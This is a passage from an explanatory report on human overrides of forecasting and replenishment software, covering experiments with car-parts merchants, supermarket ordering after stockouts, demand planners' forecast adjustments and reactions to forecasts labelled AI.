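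cov(ε, η) < −½ σ²(η).

The covariance is negative when the merchant tends to cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But a negative covariance isn't enough, because the changes also add their own variance to the forecast, whether or not they are in the right direction. The covariance must be larger in magnitude than half that variance.

This standard is harder to meet than it may sound. Suppose the software's forecast is always off by 10 units, too high half the time and too low the other half, so the variance of its error is 100. If a merchant moves every forecast by 6 units, a move in the right direction leaves an error of 4 units, and a move in the wrong direction leaves an error of 16.

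| Share of changes in the right direction | Covariance (must be below −18) | New error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 136 |
| 60% | −12 | 112 |
| 65% | −18 | 100 |
| 100% | −60 | 16 |

A merchant who is right 60% of the time has information that the software lacks but still makes the forecasts worse. Smaller changes would be safer, because if the same merchant moved each forecast by only 2 units, they would need to be right only 55% of the time to break even.

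People who change forecasts out of habit do worse, because their changes add variance with no useful covariance to offset it. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products. Habitually averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The car-parts merchants did much better. The variance of their changes was 2,361, so the covariance had to be below about −1,181. Kesavan and colleagues measured it at −2,065. The net change in the error variance was therefore

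2,361 − 2 × 2,065 ≈ −1,768.

By the same figures, the merchants overreacted only slightly to what they knew. Making every change about an eighth smaller would have reduced the variance by 1,806, the most that any uniform rescaling could achieve. Their actual changes reduced it by 1,768, which is 98% of that maximum.

None of this counts errors that all lie in one direction. If a forecast is always 20 units too high, a person or a program can see that from past results and subtract 20. The merchants' average change was only 0.32 units, so they weren't simply moving all the forecasts up or down. Kesavan and colleagues take the negative covariance as a sign that private information entered the forecasts. That is plausible, but experience with the software's errors could have the same effect. If the software regularly forecast too little for brake parts and too much for filters, a merchant could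 correct both and produce a negative covariance with an average change near zero. Better software could learn to make the same corrections.

### Margin, product age and supplier size

Kesavan and colleagues expected review to work best where merchants have the motivation, opportunity and ability to improve a forecast. They measured motivation by a product's gross margin, defined as profit per unit multiplied by the units sold in the previous year, so a cheap part that sells in large numbers can count as high-margin. Growth products give merchants an opportunity to improve the forecast because the software has little history for them.

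Supplier size is a proxy for ability because a merchant could learn about far more products from one conversation with a large supplier than with a small one. The 17 large suppliers in the experiment provided about 520 products each, and the 79 small ones about 110.

The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts, each divided by the number of stores under review. A lower figure is better.

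| Products | Automated | Reviewed | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 5.98 | 2.35 | Yes |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 | No |
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 | No |
| Large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 | No |
| Small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 | No |

Review reduced the error for growth products to about the level of established ones. The typical error for growth products fell from about 2.4 units per store to 1.5. For established products, review made no difference on average.

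The growth figure of 5.98 should be treated with some caution. Only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, and if one in seven was in the automated group, the figure comes from roughly 80 products. A few very bad forecasts could change it a lot, and its standard error is 1.63. The result is more credible because the first experiment, which used a different measure and a different kind of override, also found that merchants did better than the software on growth products.

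Profit followed a similar pattern. Review raised profit by 0.46 standard deviations more for growth products than for established ones, 0.05 more for large suppliers' products than for small suppliers', and 0.03 more for high-margin products than for low-margin ones.

Despite this large effect, growth products account for only roughly a seventh of the overall gain, because they made up about 2% of the product-store combinations in the profit analysis. Most of the extra profit came from established products, whose forecasts had on average become no more accurate.

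### Why better profit need not mean better forecasts

The average for established products combines different results for high-margin and low-margin ones. Review reduced the squared error by 0.55 among high-margin products and increased it by 0.53 among low-margin ones, although neither figure is reliable on its own. The two effects cancel out in a measure of accuracy but not in profit, because the high-margin products earn nearly all the money. Kesavan and colleagues found that review clearly increased profit on established high-margin products and had no measurable effect on low-margin ones.

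Similarly, review didn't measurably improve forecasts for large suppliers' products overall, but it raised profit on the high-margin half of those products by 0.28 standard deviations.

A more accurate forecast does not necessarily lead to more profit. Squared error gives a unit of wiper blades the same weight as a unit of alternators, regardless of how much each earns. It also treats a forecast that is 10 units too low the same as one that is 10 too high, although a missed sale and a leftover part rarely cost the same.

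Spare-parts retailers often also use forecasts to decide whether to stock a part at all. Suppose a part is worth stocking in a store if the store will sell at least one a year. If true demand is 0.6 a year and a merchant corrects the forecast from 0.1 to 0.6, the forecast becomes much more accurate, but the store wouldn't have stocked the part in either case. Correcting a forecast from 0.9 to 1.1 when true demand is 1.1 improves accuracy only slightly, but it leads the store to stock a part that is worth stocking.

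A company that judged its merchants only on forecast accuracy would conclude that they were wasting their time on established products, and might stop the reviews that earned it the most.

### How few products produced the gain

Kesavan and colleagues also ranked the products by gross margin and divided them into ten equal groups. The table shows effects in standard deviations of profit, and a positive effect means that the reviewed products earned more than the automated ones.

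| Group, by gross margin | Share of total gross margin | Effect of review on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 61.7% | +0.495 |
| Second | 21.0% | +0.233 |
| Third | 8.5% | +0.071 |
| Fourth | 3.7% | +0.018 |
| Fifth | 1.2% | +0.002 |
| Sixth | 1.3% | −0.003 |
| Seventh | 1.5% | −0.041 |
| Eighth | 0.7% | −0.026 |
| Ninth | 0.4% | −0.006 |
| Lowest tenth | 0.2% | +0.004 |

The right-hand column sums to a net benefit of 0.748. The top two groups contribute 0.728 of it, or 97.3%. Some concentration is expected, because the same two groups also earned 83% of the gross margin, and merchants can't add much money to products that make hardly any.

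Review reduced profit in the seventh and eighth groups, and probably in the ninth. The seventh group earned 1.5% of the gross margin, but the loss there equaled 5.5% of the total net benefit. Relative to what the products earned, that loss was larger than the gain in the highest tenth.

The merchants changed 79% of the forecasts for established low-margin products and 82% of those for established high-margin products. Their changes to the high-margin forecasts were somewhat larger, averaging about 17%, compared with 13% for the low-margin ones.

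Reviewing only the top three groups would have produced about 107% of the net benefit with 30% of the products, which supports being selective about what people review. The 107% is probably a little too high, because the best groups were chosen after the results were known, and the estimate for the highest tenth alone could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A retailer could still apply such a rule in advance, because it knows last year's gross margins before any review starts.

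### Why one experiment found a loss and the other a gain

Both experiments probably took place at the same retailer. Neither paper names it, but in 2021 George Mason University reported that Kushwaha and Kesavan were working with the first retailer on further experiments about joint decisions by people and AI. Both experiments also left about the same share of cases to the software. If it was the same company, differences between retailers can't explain the opposite results, but the software, the merchants and the market could all have changed between the experiments.

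The type of override is a more promising explanation. In the first experiment, merchants could only veto removals, so every override kept stock in a store. If merchants were too attached to their products, there were no overrides in the other direction to offset that bias. In the second experiment, they could move a forecast up or down, by a little or a lot, and the average change was close to zero. The algorithm then turned the adjusted forecast into a stocking decision, so a merchant's small mistake might not change what was stocked, whereas a mistaken veto in the first experiment always left a part on the shelf.

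There is some evidence that managers in this trade tend to overstock. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer, where managers could overrule the software in both directions. For company-owned stores, only 7% of their overrides were downward, meaning they chose not to stock a part the software had recommended. The other 93% presumably added parts the software would have left out.

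In the product category that the four researchers examined, managers overrode 48% of recommendations, and about four in five of those overrides (38% of all decisions) were probably mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation that they might have improved. The study isn't an experiment, so it can't show what the same stores would have earned without the managers. But its results are consistent with the first experiment's finding that people who overrule stocking decisions do so too often, and with both experiments' finding that their judgement is most useful where the software has little history.

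The lean towards more stock also varies. At independently owned stores, 37% of overrides went downward. The managers said these owners were more careful with cash and saw the software as a ploy to sell them parts. Giving in to the owners made the decisions worse, because the managers often turned down parts that would probably have sold. A merchant's override can therefore reflect the store owner's wishes as well as what the merchant knows about demand.

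Theory also gives some support to changing inputs. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* argues that human forecasts used as inputs can improve an algorithm's predictions, even if the human forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's own. It recommends asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it hasn't used, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The merchants in the second experiment did something similar, since they started from the software's number and changed it.

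The mix of products could also matter. The first experiment covered only products that the software had flagged as underperforming, and in the second, review lowered profit on several groups of weak products. The two experiments may therefore largely agree, with the second including more of the parts that merchants judge well. But a part can earn a lot across the chain and still sell badly in some stores. In the second experiment, the high-margin half of the products faced removal from an average of 33 stores each, compared with 9 for the low-margin half, so the first experiment's removal lists may have included many valuable parts too.

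The software may also have been worse the second time. Larger errors give a well-informed merchant more to correct and make a change of a given size more likely to help. The merchants may have improved too, especially if the retailer had told them how much their earlier overrides had cost.

The type of override seems the most likely of these explanations, because it fits both the one-way vetoes of the first experiment and the balanced changes of the second. Neither experiment tested it directly. A direct test would let the same merchants, using the same software, change the forecast for some randomly chosen products and only veto the final decision for others.

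## Supermarket staff who order less after a stockout

Car-parts managers who overrule their software tend to stock too much, but supermarket staff who overrule theirs on chilled food usually order less than it proposes. At the European chain that Bengü Özdemir and Antti Tenhiälä studied in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, staff cut the proposed order almost three times as often as they raised it. They were also more likely to cut an order if the product had recently sold out, when one might expect them to order extra.

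The chain had used its replenishment software for more than three years. In each store, one employee per product group confirmed or changed the order quantities the software proposed, without seeing how it had calculated them. The goods arrived two to four days later and had to last until the next possible delivery, one to seven days after that.

### Informed and uninformed overrides

Staff can have good reasons to change an order. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examined 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. Managers regularly brought orders forward from busy days to quieter ones. The software did not account for the labour of handling deliveries. A manager who ordered washing powder for Tuesday instead of Friday spared staff some unpacking during the weekend rush. Ordering early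 could also increase sales by keeping the shelves fuller. The researchers then built a rule that learned from the managers' changes. It outperformed the managers by spreading the work more evenly with about the same amount of stock.

Other overrides happen because the software's instructions are hard to follow. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software specifies which box workers should use for an order and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box. Sun and colleagues call a change an information deviation if the worker has a better solution because of information the algorithm lacks, and a complexity deviation if the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly. Complexity deviations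 can happen when an order contains many items or items with unusual shapes, according to Olin Blog's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*.

The researchers wrote an algorithm that predicted when a worker would switch to a larger box and proposed the larger box from the start. They tested it in a 2018 randomized experiment with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages where the algorithm expected a switch, the share moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

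A packer who fits everything into a smaller box than the software chose has plainly found a better solution. A changed food order is harder to judge, because an employee who cuts an order for lasagne may know that the office building next door will be closed or may have misread the sales figures, and the order log looks the same either way. Özdemir and Tenhiälä proposed a recent stockout as a sign to help retailers tell the two apart.

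### Censorship bias and anchoring

Suppose a store usually orders 30 chilled lasagnes to cover three days, but this time they sell out at the end of the second day. The software estimates that customers would have bought 45 over the three days and proposes 50 for the next delivery. The employee's screen shows sales of 30.

Censorship bias is the tendency to mistake sales for demand after a stockout. An employee with this bias would expect to throw away 20 lasagnes from an order of 50. Anchoring is the tendency to judge a number by comparing it with one already in mind. An employee who anchors on past orders would compare the 50 with the usual 30 and also find it too high. Either employee might cut the order to 35, and the store would probably run out again.

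The two biases can also occur separately. If there has been no stockout and the software proposes 50 because it forecasts a busy weekend, only anchoring would lead to a cut. If ten of the 30 lasagnes arrive damaged and the other 20 sell out, the software might still propose the usual 30. That matches the employee's habit, but it is well above the recorded sales of 20, so censorship bias could lead to a cut.

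Feiler, Tong and Larrick demonstrated censorship bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the figures one can see, in *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments* (2013). In their studies, the bias was stronger when more of the data was hidden or when the underlying quantity varied more. Feiler (2012) reports in *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments* that the bias occurs even when people are fully aware that some of the data are censored.

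In *Observation Bias*, Rudi and Drake (2014) told business students the true distribution of demand, which averaged 1,000 units, so the students had no reason to learn from sales. They also gave the students a lecture that covered hidden demand. Each student then placed 50 orders. Some saw the demand after every round, and others saw only their sales. The analysis includes 269 students.

| Product | Best order | Average order, demand visible | Average order, only sales visible |
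|---|---|---|---|
| High margin | 1,270 | 1,081 | 964 |
| Low margin | 730 | 837 | 690 |

Students who saw only sales ordered less of both products. This raised the expected cost of shortages and leftovers by 17% for the high-margin product, because students already ordered too little of it. The expected cost fell by 10% for the low-margin product, because students otherwise tended to order too much. Censorship bias is therefore most harmful where a missed sale is expensive compared with a leftover unit.

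The bias is hard to correct partly because businesses count leftovers but rarely count missed sales. Rudi and Drake cite an account of flu vaccine production in the United States. Manufacturers made 95 million doses for the 2002–2003 season, and 12 million went unused. For the next season they made 83 million, exactly the number used the year before, and there were "widespread" shortages. The account gives a figure for the surplus but not for the shortages.

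Shop employees could be less prone to the bias than students because real stockouts bring customer complaints, or more prone to it because they deal with hundreds of products a day and have little time to think about any one of them.

### What staff did after a stockout

Özdemir and Tenhiälä collected 20,787 ordering decisions from three stores over 12 weeks, covering 472 packaged meats and ready-made meals, none of them on promotion. These products spoil, but stores count them in whole pieces, so the records show clearly when stock reached zero. The employees earned a fixed salary and a bonus that depended on the store's annual profit. Unlike the analysts at Target Canada, they had no personal target that could give them a reason to place a bad order.

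The software proposed ordering nothing in nearly half of all decisions. When it did propose an order, staff cut it about 16% of the time, or in 8.6% of all decisions. They cut 14.6% of these orders when the product had not run out in the previous seven days and 20.7% when it had. They also increased orders less often after a stockout, 3.5% of the time compared with 6.1%.

Part of this difference comes from anchoring and from the kinds of product that tend to run out. After allowing for both, Özdemir and Tenhiälä estimate that a recent stockout raised the likelihood of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, about a fifth of the 8.6% base rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be very small. Anchoring had a larger effect. The likelihood of a cut rose by 3.5 points if a proposal grew by the size of the week's average order, for example from 30 lasagnes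 to 60.

When staff cut a proposed order after a stockout, the predicted chance that the product would run out before the next possible delivery was 37%, compared with 15% after other cuts. The extra stockouts came before the last day of that period, when the store could still lose sales. The predicted chance of a stockout after a cut was not clearly different for large and small proposals. Although anchoring accounts for more of the cuts, a recent stockout is a better sign that a cut will be followed by a stockout.

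### Separating cause from correlation

The gap between 37% and 15% doesn't by itself measure the effect of a bias. A product that ran out last week may run out often, whatever the staff do. An employee may also cut an order for a reason missing from the data, such as a conversation with a regular customer, and that reason may affect sales too.

Özdemir and Tenhiälä deal with this by estimating two equations together, a method that statisticians call a recursive bivariate probit. Without the control variables, the equations are

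cut score = 0.172 *R* + 0.335 *P* + ε

stockout score = 0.817 *C* + 0.542 *R* + 0.218 (*C* × *R*) + ξ.

*R* is 1 if the product ran out in the past week and 0 if it didn't, and *C* is 1 if the employee cut the order. *P* compares the proposal with the average past order. The normal curve converts the score into a probability, which rises with the score. The terms ε and ξ stand for everything not in the data.

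The method allows ε and ξ to be correlated. If staff cut orders partly because they have private information that demand will be weak, the correlation will be negative, because weak demand also makes a stockout less likely. The estimated correlation is −0.18, which fits the idea that staff based some of the cuts on such information.

To isolate the effect of a cut, the model also uses factors that should influence whether an employee cuts an order but should not affect stockouts in any other way. The researchers took 14 of these from earlier work, including the item's size, its price and the weather. The assumption that these factors affect stockouts only through cuts is the weakest part of the method. Staff cut more orders for periods that included an unusually hot day, for example, but hot weather may also change how many ready-made meals customers want.

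Based on the coefficients, only part of the gap is specific to cuts made after a stockout. A recent stockout adds 0.542 to the stockout score even if the employee confirms the proposal, because some products run out repeatedly. That alone would raise the chance of a stockout after a cut from 15% to about 30%. A further 0.218, which applies only when a cut follows a stockout, adds about 7 percentage points. Only those 7 points suggest that staff used worse judgment in these cuts than in their other cuts.

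In their *Online Supplement to Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä tested other explanations for the cuts. One was that the software might exaggerate lost sales after a stockout, which would justify ordering less. The researchers had no access to the software's formulas, so they made their own forecasts, with an allowance for lost sales. These averaged about half a unit higher than the software's proposals. Staff were, sensibly, more likely to cut a proposal that exceeded the independent forecast, but a recent stockout still made a cut more likely.

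The staff were also not reacting to food they had just thrown away or compensating for an order they had previously raised. Their cuts varied with the day of delivery, so they may have been considering the work of unpacking, like the managers in van Donselaar and colleagues' stores.

The effect on cutting orders disappears if "recent" means the past one or two days instead of the past seven. Özdemir and Tenhiälä suggest that employees still remember the empty shelf clearly that soon after a stockout. This explanation is plausible and would mean that a reminder could help, but they didn't test it.

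### Blocking selected cuts

A retailer could set the software to block a cut to an order if the product has run out in the past seven days, and let staff cut any other order. Özdemir and Tenhiälä simulated this rule with records from two other stores of the same chain, collected a year later. Staff there had cut 842 of 3,901 proposed orders. A stockout followed 154 of those cuts, and the other 688 (82%) reduced stock without emptying the shelf.

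The researchers call the 154 cases self-inflicted stockouts. For each cut that a rule would have blocked, they estimated the extra sales if the product had run out, and the extra cost of holding and wasting stock. They compared the rule with two simpler ones that block cuts based on size, using the average cut of eight units as the threshold.

| Cuts that the rule blocks | Number blocked | Followed by a stockout | Change in profit | Change in holding costs | Benefit divided by cost |
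|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 (20%) | +0.60% | +4.10% | 0.6 |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 (15%) | +1.34% | +3.58% | 1.5 |
| After a recent stockout | 128 | 51 (40%) | +1.05% | +1.02% | 4.3 |

The profit column includes only the gain from extra sales, before holding costs. A 1% change in profit and a 1% change in holding costs are different amounts of money, so the last column multiplies the change in profit by 4.14, which is the average profit on a unit divided by the estimated cost of holding one. This conversion is rough because the totals also depend on how many units a store sells and holds.

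The size of a cut was a poor predictor of a stockout. Stockouts followed 18% of all cuts, and the rates for small and large cuts were both close to that. The rule based on recent stockouts would have blocked 15% of the cuts and caught 33% of the self-inflicted stockouts. In these two stores, 40% of the cuts made after a stockout led to another, compared with 14% of the other cuts. These shares are very close to the model's predictions for the first three stores, 37% and 15%, which makes a recent stockout more credible as a warning sign.

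The rule would still have overruled staff in 77 cases where the cut did no visible harm. It also would not have prevented all 51 stockouts. Özdemir and Tenhiälä acknowledge that some products would have run out anyway, only later, so 33% is the most the rule could have achieved. A stockout after a cut doesn't prove that the cut was a mistake, because products sometimes run out even with the best order.

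The benefit also depends on how much a missed sale costs, and the calculation counts only the lost profit. Özdemir and Tenhiälä cite a study of another grocery retailer that put the further cost, such as lost loyalty, at six times the lost profit. At that figure, the benefit of blocking cuts after a stockout would be more than 28 times its cost, and blocking small cuts would also pay. But if stockouts are that expensive and the software doesn't already allow for it, the chain has reason to raise the proposed orders, including those that staff never change.

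Substitution between products works in the other direction. A customer who finds no beef lasagne may buy the vegetable one, and then the store loses little or nothing. The simulation leaves this out. It also can't show how employees would respond to a refusal. Some might cut other orders more deeply to compensate, or stop reading the proposals they can't reduce.

All of the evidence comes from one chain and two groups of perishable products. One employee was responsible for each group in each store, so the main results describe the habits of about six people, and the test of the rule covers only about four. Özdemir and Tenhiälä expect staff to misread shampoo sales in the same way, although staff may cut fewer orders for products that don't spoil.

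*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a talk about a field experiment with store managers, describes managers who instead tended to raise the quantities that the software recommended. They also followed the software least when it was most accurate. A rule against cutting orders would do little in such stores.

The software could warn the employee that the last sales figure came from a period with a stockout and then accept the employee's decision, instead of refusing the cut. Tong, Feiler and Larrick (2018), in *A Behavioral Remedy for the Censorship Bias*, propose that people write down their own estimate of demand for every period. For the lasagnes that sold out a day early, the employee would have to estimate the number customers had wanted, and might well enter more than 30. With either method, the employee could still cut the next order if the office building was about to close.

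## Demand planners who adjust forecasts

A demand planner at a manufacturer forecasts sales for the whole company, usually a month at a time, whereas a supermarket employee orders for one store a few days ahead. The company uses the planner's forecasts to decide how much its factories should make. For *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues watched planners at work in three manufacturers of drugs, food and household products, and in a retailer that forecast weekly.

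At the start of each period, software extrapolated from each product's past sales to forecast its future sales. People from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review the forecasts. They brought promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock reports and news from customers, and the software could highlight products whose recent forecasts had large errors. If marketing had planned a two-for-one offer on shampoo for May, they might raise that month's forecast from 10,000 bottles to 14,000. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in the other.

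### Forecast value added

Companies can measure whether these meetings are worthwhile by calculating forecast value added, the improvement in accuracy that comes from the adjustment:

forecast value added = |software's forecast − actual sales| − |final forecast − actual sales|

The vertical bars mean the sign of each error is ignored. A positive result means the adjustment helped. The table shows four months of figures, in cases, for an imaginary washing powder.

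| Month | Software's forecast | Final forecast | Actual sales | Software's error | Final error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,150 | 150 | 50 | +100 |
| February | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| March | 1,050 | 900 | 950 | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| April | 1,000 | 1,030 | 980 | 20 | 50 | −30 |

Over the four months, the planner's adjustments reduced the total error by 20 cases, an average of 5 a month, from 8.9% of sales to 8.4%. In February the planner was right to raise the forecast but raised it too far. A change in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the software's error, so any increase of less than 200 cases that month would have reduced the error.

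The calculation doesn't require an experiment, because the software's forecast stays on record after the planner replaces it. But it assumes that the company would have sold the same amount whichever forecast it used.

A forecast that the planner leaves alone has a value added of zero, even if it is badly wrong. At the three manufacturers, the forecasts that planners left alone had an average error of 60.5% of actual sales but a median error of 13.6%, because most were fairly accurate and a few were terrible. Repeating the previous month's sales would have produced an average error of 37.5%, so planners failed to correct some forecasts that needed it.

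A positive score can also overstate a planner's skill if the software's forecasts are poor. When the retailer's staff lowered a forecast, they cut the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but using the previous week's sales as the forecast would have cut it to 24.5%.

### Raising and lowering a forecast

Planners do better when they lower a forecast than when they raise it. The 2006 figures show the difference clearly.

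| Adjustment | Software's average error | Average error after adjustment | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

Together, these figures imply that adjustments reduced the manufacturers' average error by about 4 percentage points and increased the retailer's by about 13. At the manufacturers, a few very bad upward adjustments caused most of the added error, but the median error of the forecasts they raised fell from 20.2% to 17.6%.

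Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast between raising and lowering a forecast. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units. If a planner raises that to 150 and the company sells 50, the error grows from 100% of sales to 200%. If a planner lowers it to 50 and the company sells 150, the error grows only from 33% to 67%, though both planners moved the forecast 50 units the wrong way. The last column of the table doesn't have this problem, and there too planners went wrong more often when they raised a forecast.

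Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to optimism. A product manager who has organised a promotion is likely to expect it to work. They also found that the retailer's staff often confused the forecast with a decision about how much to stock. In the worked example from the section on Nike and Target Canada, a shop that expects to sell 100 units should order 117. If an employee enters 117 as the forecast, the software adds its own allowance of 17 and orders 134.

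Two details support this explanation for the retailer. The forecasts that its staff chose to raise had a median error of zero beforehand, so there was no general shortfall to correct. Also, other things being equal, about 57% of one week's error on these products reappeared the next week, as one would expect if staff were deliberately keeping forecasts high rather than misjudging a single promotion. A planner who keeps a forecast high on purpose might be making a reasonable stocking decision but entering it in the wrong field of the software, and forecast value added would still count it as a forecasting mistake.

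The same asymmetry appears beyond these four companies. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies with a common method. It confirmed that raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one typically helped, particularly when the cut was large.

Overall, adjustments improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the SKUs, though the share varied between datasets. That is a weak result for a process that takes so much of managers' time, but random adjustments would do worse. They would improve fewer than half of the forecasts, because some changes in the right direction would go too far.

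### Small and large adjustments

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the 2006 study, covers more than 60,000 forecasts from the four companies. Adjustments increased accuracy on average at three of them. The best-known finding about the size of adjustments, also from this paper, is that larger ones tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it.

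The likely reason is that planners make large changes when they have strong information and small ones when they are unsure. The earlier draft split each company's adjustments into two halves by size and counted how often those in each half went in the right direction.

| | Small increase | Large increase | Small cut | Large cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 55% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer | 36% | 61% | 77% | 82% |

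Planners chose the size of each adjustment themselves, so the records of which adjustments turned out well don't show that planners should make bigger changes. If a planner has only a vague feeling that sales will rise, doubling the increase doesn't make that feeling more reliable.

An obvious remedy is to forbid small adjustments. In the 2006 draft, Fildes and colleagues tested this and other rules on later forecasts they had held back for testing. The table gives the average percentage error under each rule. The last column comes from a statistical model, fitted to earlier forecasts, that gives separate weights to the planners' increases and cuts.

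| Adjustment | Software alone | Planner's forecast | Without the smaller half of changes | Every change halved | Changes reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 38.1 | 32.9 |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6 | 29.8 | 36.0 | 49.3 | 28.6 |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 27.4 |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2 | 23.6 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 18.9 |

Forbidding small changes made the forecasts worse, because small cuts were usually in the right direction but too small. The rule would still make sense for a company that cared more about its planners' time than about the lost accuracy. Halving every change improved the forecasts that planners had raised, which they tended to raise too far, but made many of the forecasts they had rightly cut less accurate.

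Reweighting did best overall, but for the manufacturers' increases its average error was about the same as that from ignoring the planners. The 2025 analysis by Fildes and colleagues also found that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted forecasts improved them. Neither result shows what would happen if planners knew about the correction. The 2006 draft warns that they might put in less effort, or exaggerate their changes to get the number they wanted.

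### What planners know

The case for letting planners change forecasts is that they have private information, such as news of promotions, price changes and customers' plans. Yet Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence in the 147,000 forecasts that planners used it effectively. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, mention a large error in the previous forecast as one possible trigger. For example, a planner who cuts the April forecast because a product sold unusually badly in March, for no lasting reason, is reacting to chance.

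In the 2006 draft, adjustments that followed the latest movement in sales reduced the median error by 6 percentage points when sales were rising and by 12 when they were falling. Adjustments against the latest movement made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suspect that the event that prompted the adjustment, such as a promotion, had often already begun to affect sales. If so, some of what the planners seemed to know was already in the sales record, where better software could have detected it.

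The companies also made it hard for planners to learn from their mistakes. Three of the four systems let planners record their reasons for a change, but planners did this too inconsistently to be able to explain their past adjustments from the notes. Their screens didn't clearly show earlier errors. No company looked into why adjustments had gone in the wrong direction, though about a third of them had.

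The data don't support the idea that many of those planners were right about an event and wrong only about the month. At the manufacturers, after a planner had moved a forecast the wrong way, 33% of the next period's adjustments were wrong too, and for increases the figure was 43%.

Better feedback might not stop planners from making harmful adjustments. Fildes and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept making them while a display showed that the changes were costing them money.

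### Reactions to a forecast labelled AI

This could change when a company replaces its old forecasting model with an AI system, because planners may judge the new system differently. In *Is AI an Algorithm by Any Other Name?* (2026), McKinley, Brau, Aloysius and Rossiter Hofer tested this possibility in two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that had moved from a traditional model to an AI system.

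In the laboratory, telling people that a forecast came from AI made no clear difference on its own, but when forecasts were poor, people changed them more if they believed an AI had produced them. The same thing happened at the retailer, where planners also made larger changes to the AI forecasts in general.

The difference between the two settings calls for caution about that general effect. At the retailer, the software changed along with its name, and planners who were used to the old model may have been wary of anything unfamiliar. The stronger reaction to poor performance is better established, since it also appeared in experiments designed to isolate the effect of the label.

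McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, a summary for managers, attribute this to disappointed expectations. People expect more from AI because they know it uses more data and more complex methods, so they react more strongly when it performs badly. Brau adds that companies usually adjust their planning processes over time until they work reasonably well. A new system can disrupt those processes, making stock levels more volatile and leaving more gaps on the shelves.

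This only partly resembles algorithm aversion. The participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments often abandoned the model, while the retailer's planners kept using the software. Their changes also made sense, since they lowered forecasts that had been too high and raised those that had been too low. A large correction to a bad forecast is a mistake only if it overshoots. The planners also made smaller changes as the software improved, so they noticed the improvement.

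In a study of sales forecasting, Beese and Fahse (2023, *Modern Centaurs*) found that participants' changes consistently made an AI system's forecasts less accurate. At first, participants underestimated the system and overestimated their ability to improve on it. Their opinion of it soon rose, they changed their behaviour, and the combined results improved. A company that introduces AI forecasts should therefore expect the most unhelpful overrides in the first months, when it probably also most wants people to check the forecasts.

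### Automation, limited adjustment and joint forecasting

In the studies so far, people reviewed a finished forecast. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment that varied how much of the forecasting work people did. It took place at a multinational consumer-goods company that supplies one of China's largest online retailers, and covered 1,888 SKUs and 15 forecasters, each with more than four years of experience.

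The company produced its forecast in six steps, and the researchers randomly assigned each SKU to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks. Under automation (873 SKUs), the software did everything. Under limited adjustment (746 SKUs), people could intervene at the two main steps, which were estimating the retailer's share of total demand and deciding how much weight to give the retailer's own forecast against the company's. Under joint forecasting (269 SKUs), people took part in all six steps, including checking product codes and reviewing the final figures. Because this took so much work, the researchers capped the number of SKUs in the group.

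They called a product new if the company had launched it less than six months earlier, and established otherwise. The table shows the estimated average errors of two-week and 13-week forecasts, as a share of actual demand.

| Forecast | Automation | Limited adjustment | Joint forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New products, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
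| Established products, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established products, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

For new products, automation had the lowest error over two weeks, although its lead over limited adjustment could be due to chance. Over 13 weeks, the two were about equally good. Joint forecasting was clearly the worst for new products over both periods. For established products, limited adjustment did best over two weeks and joint forecasting did best over 13 weeks.

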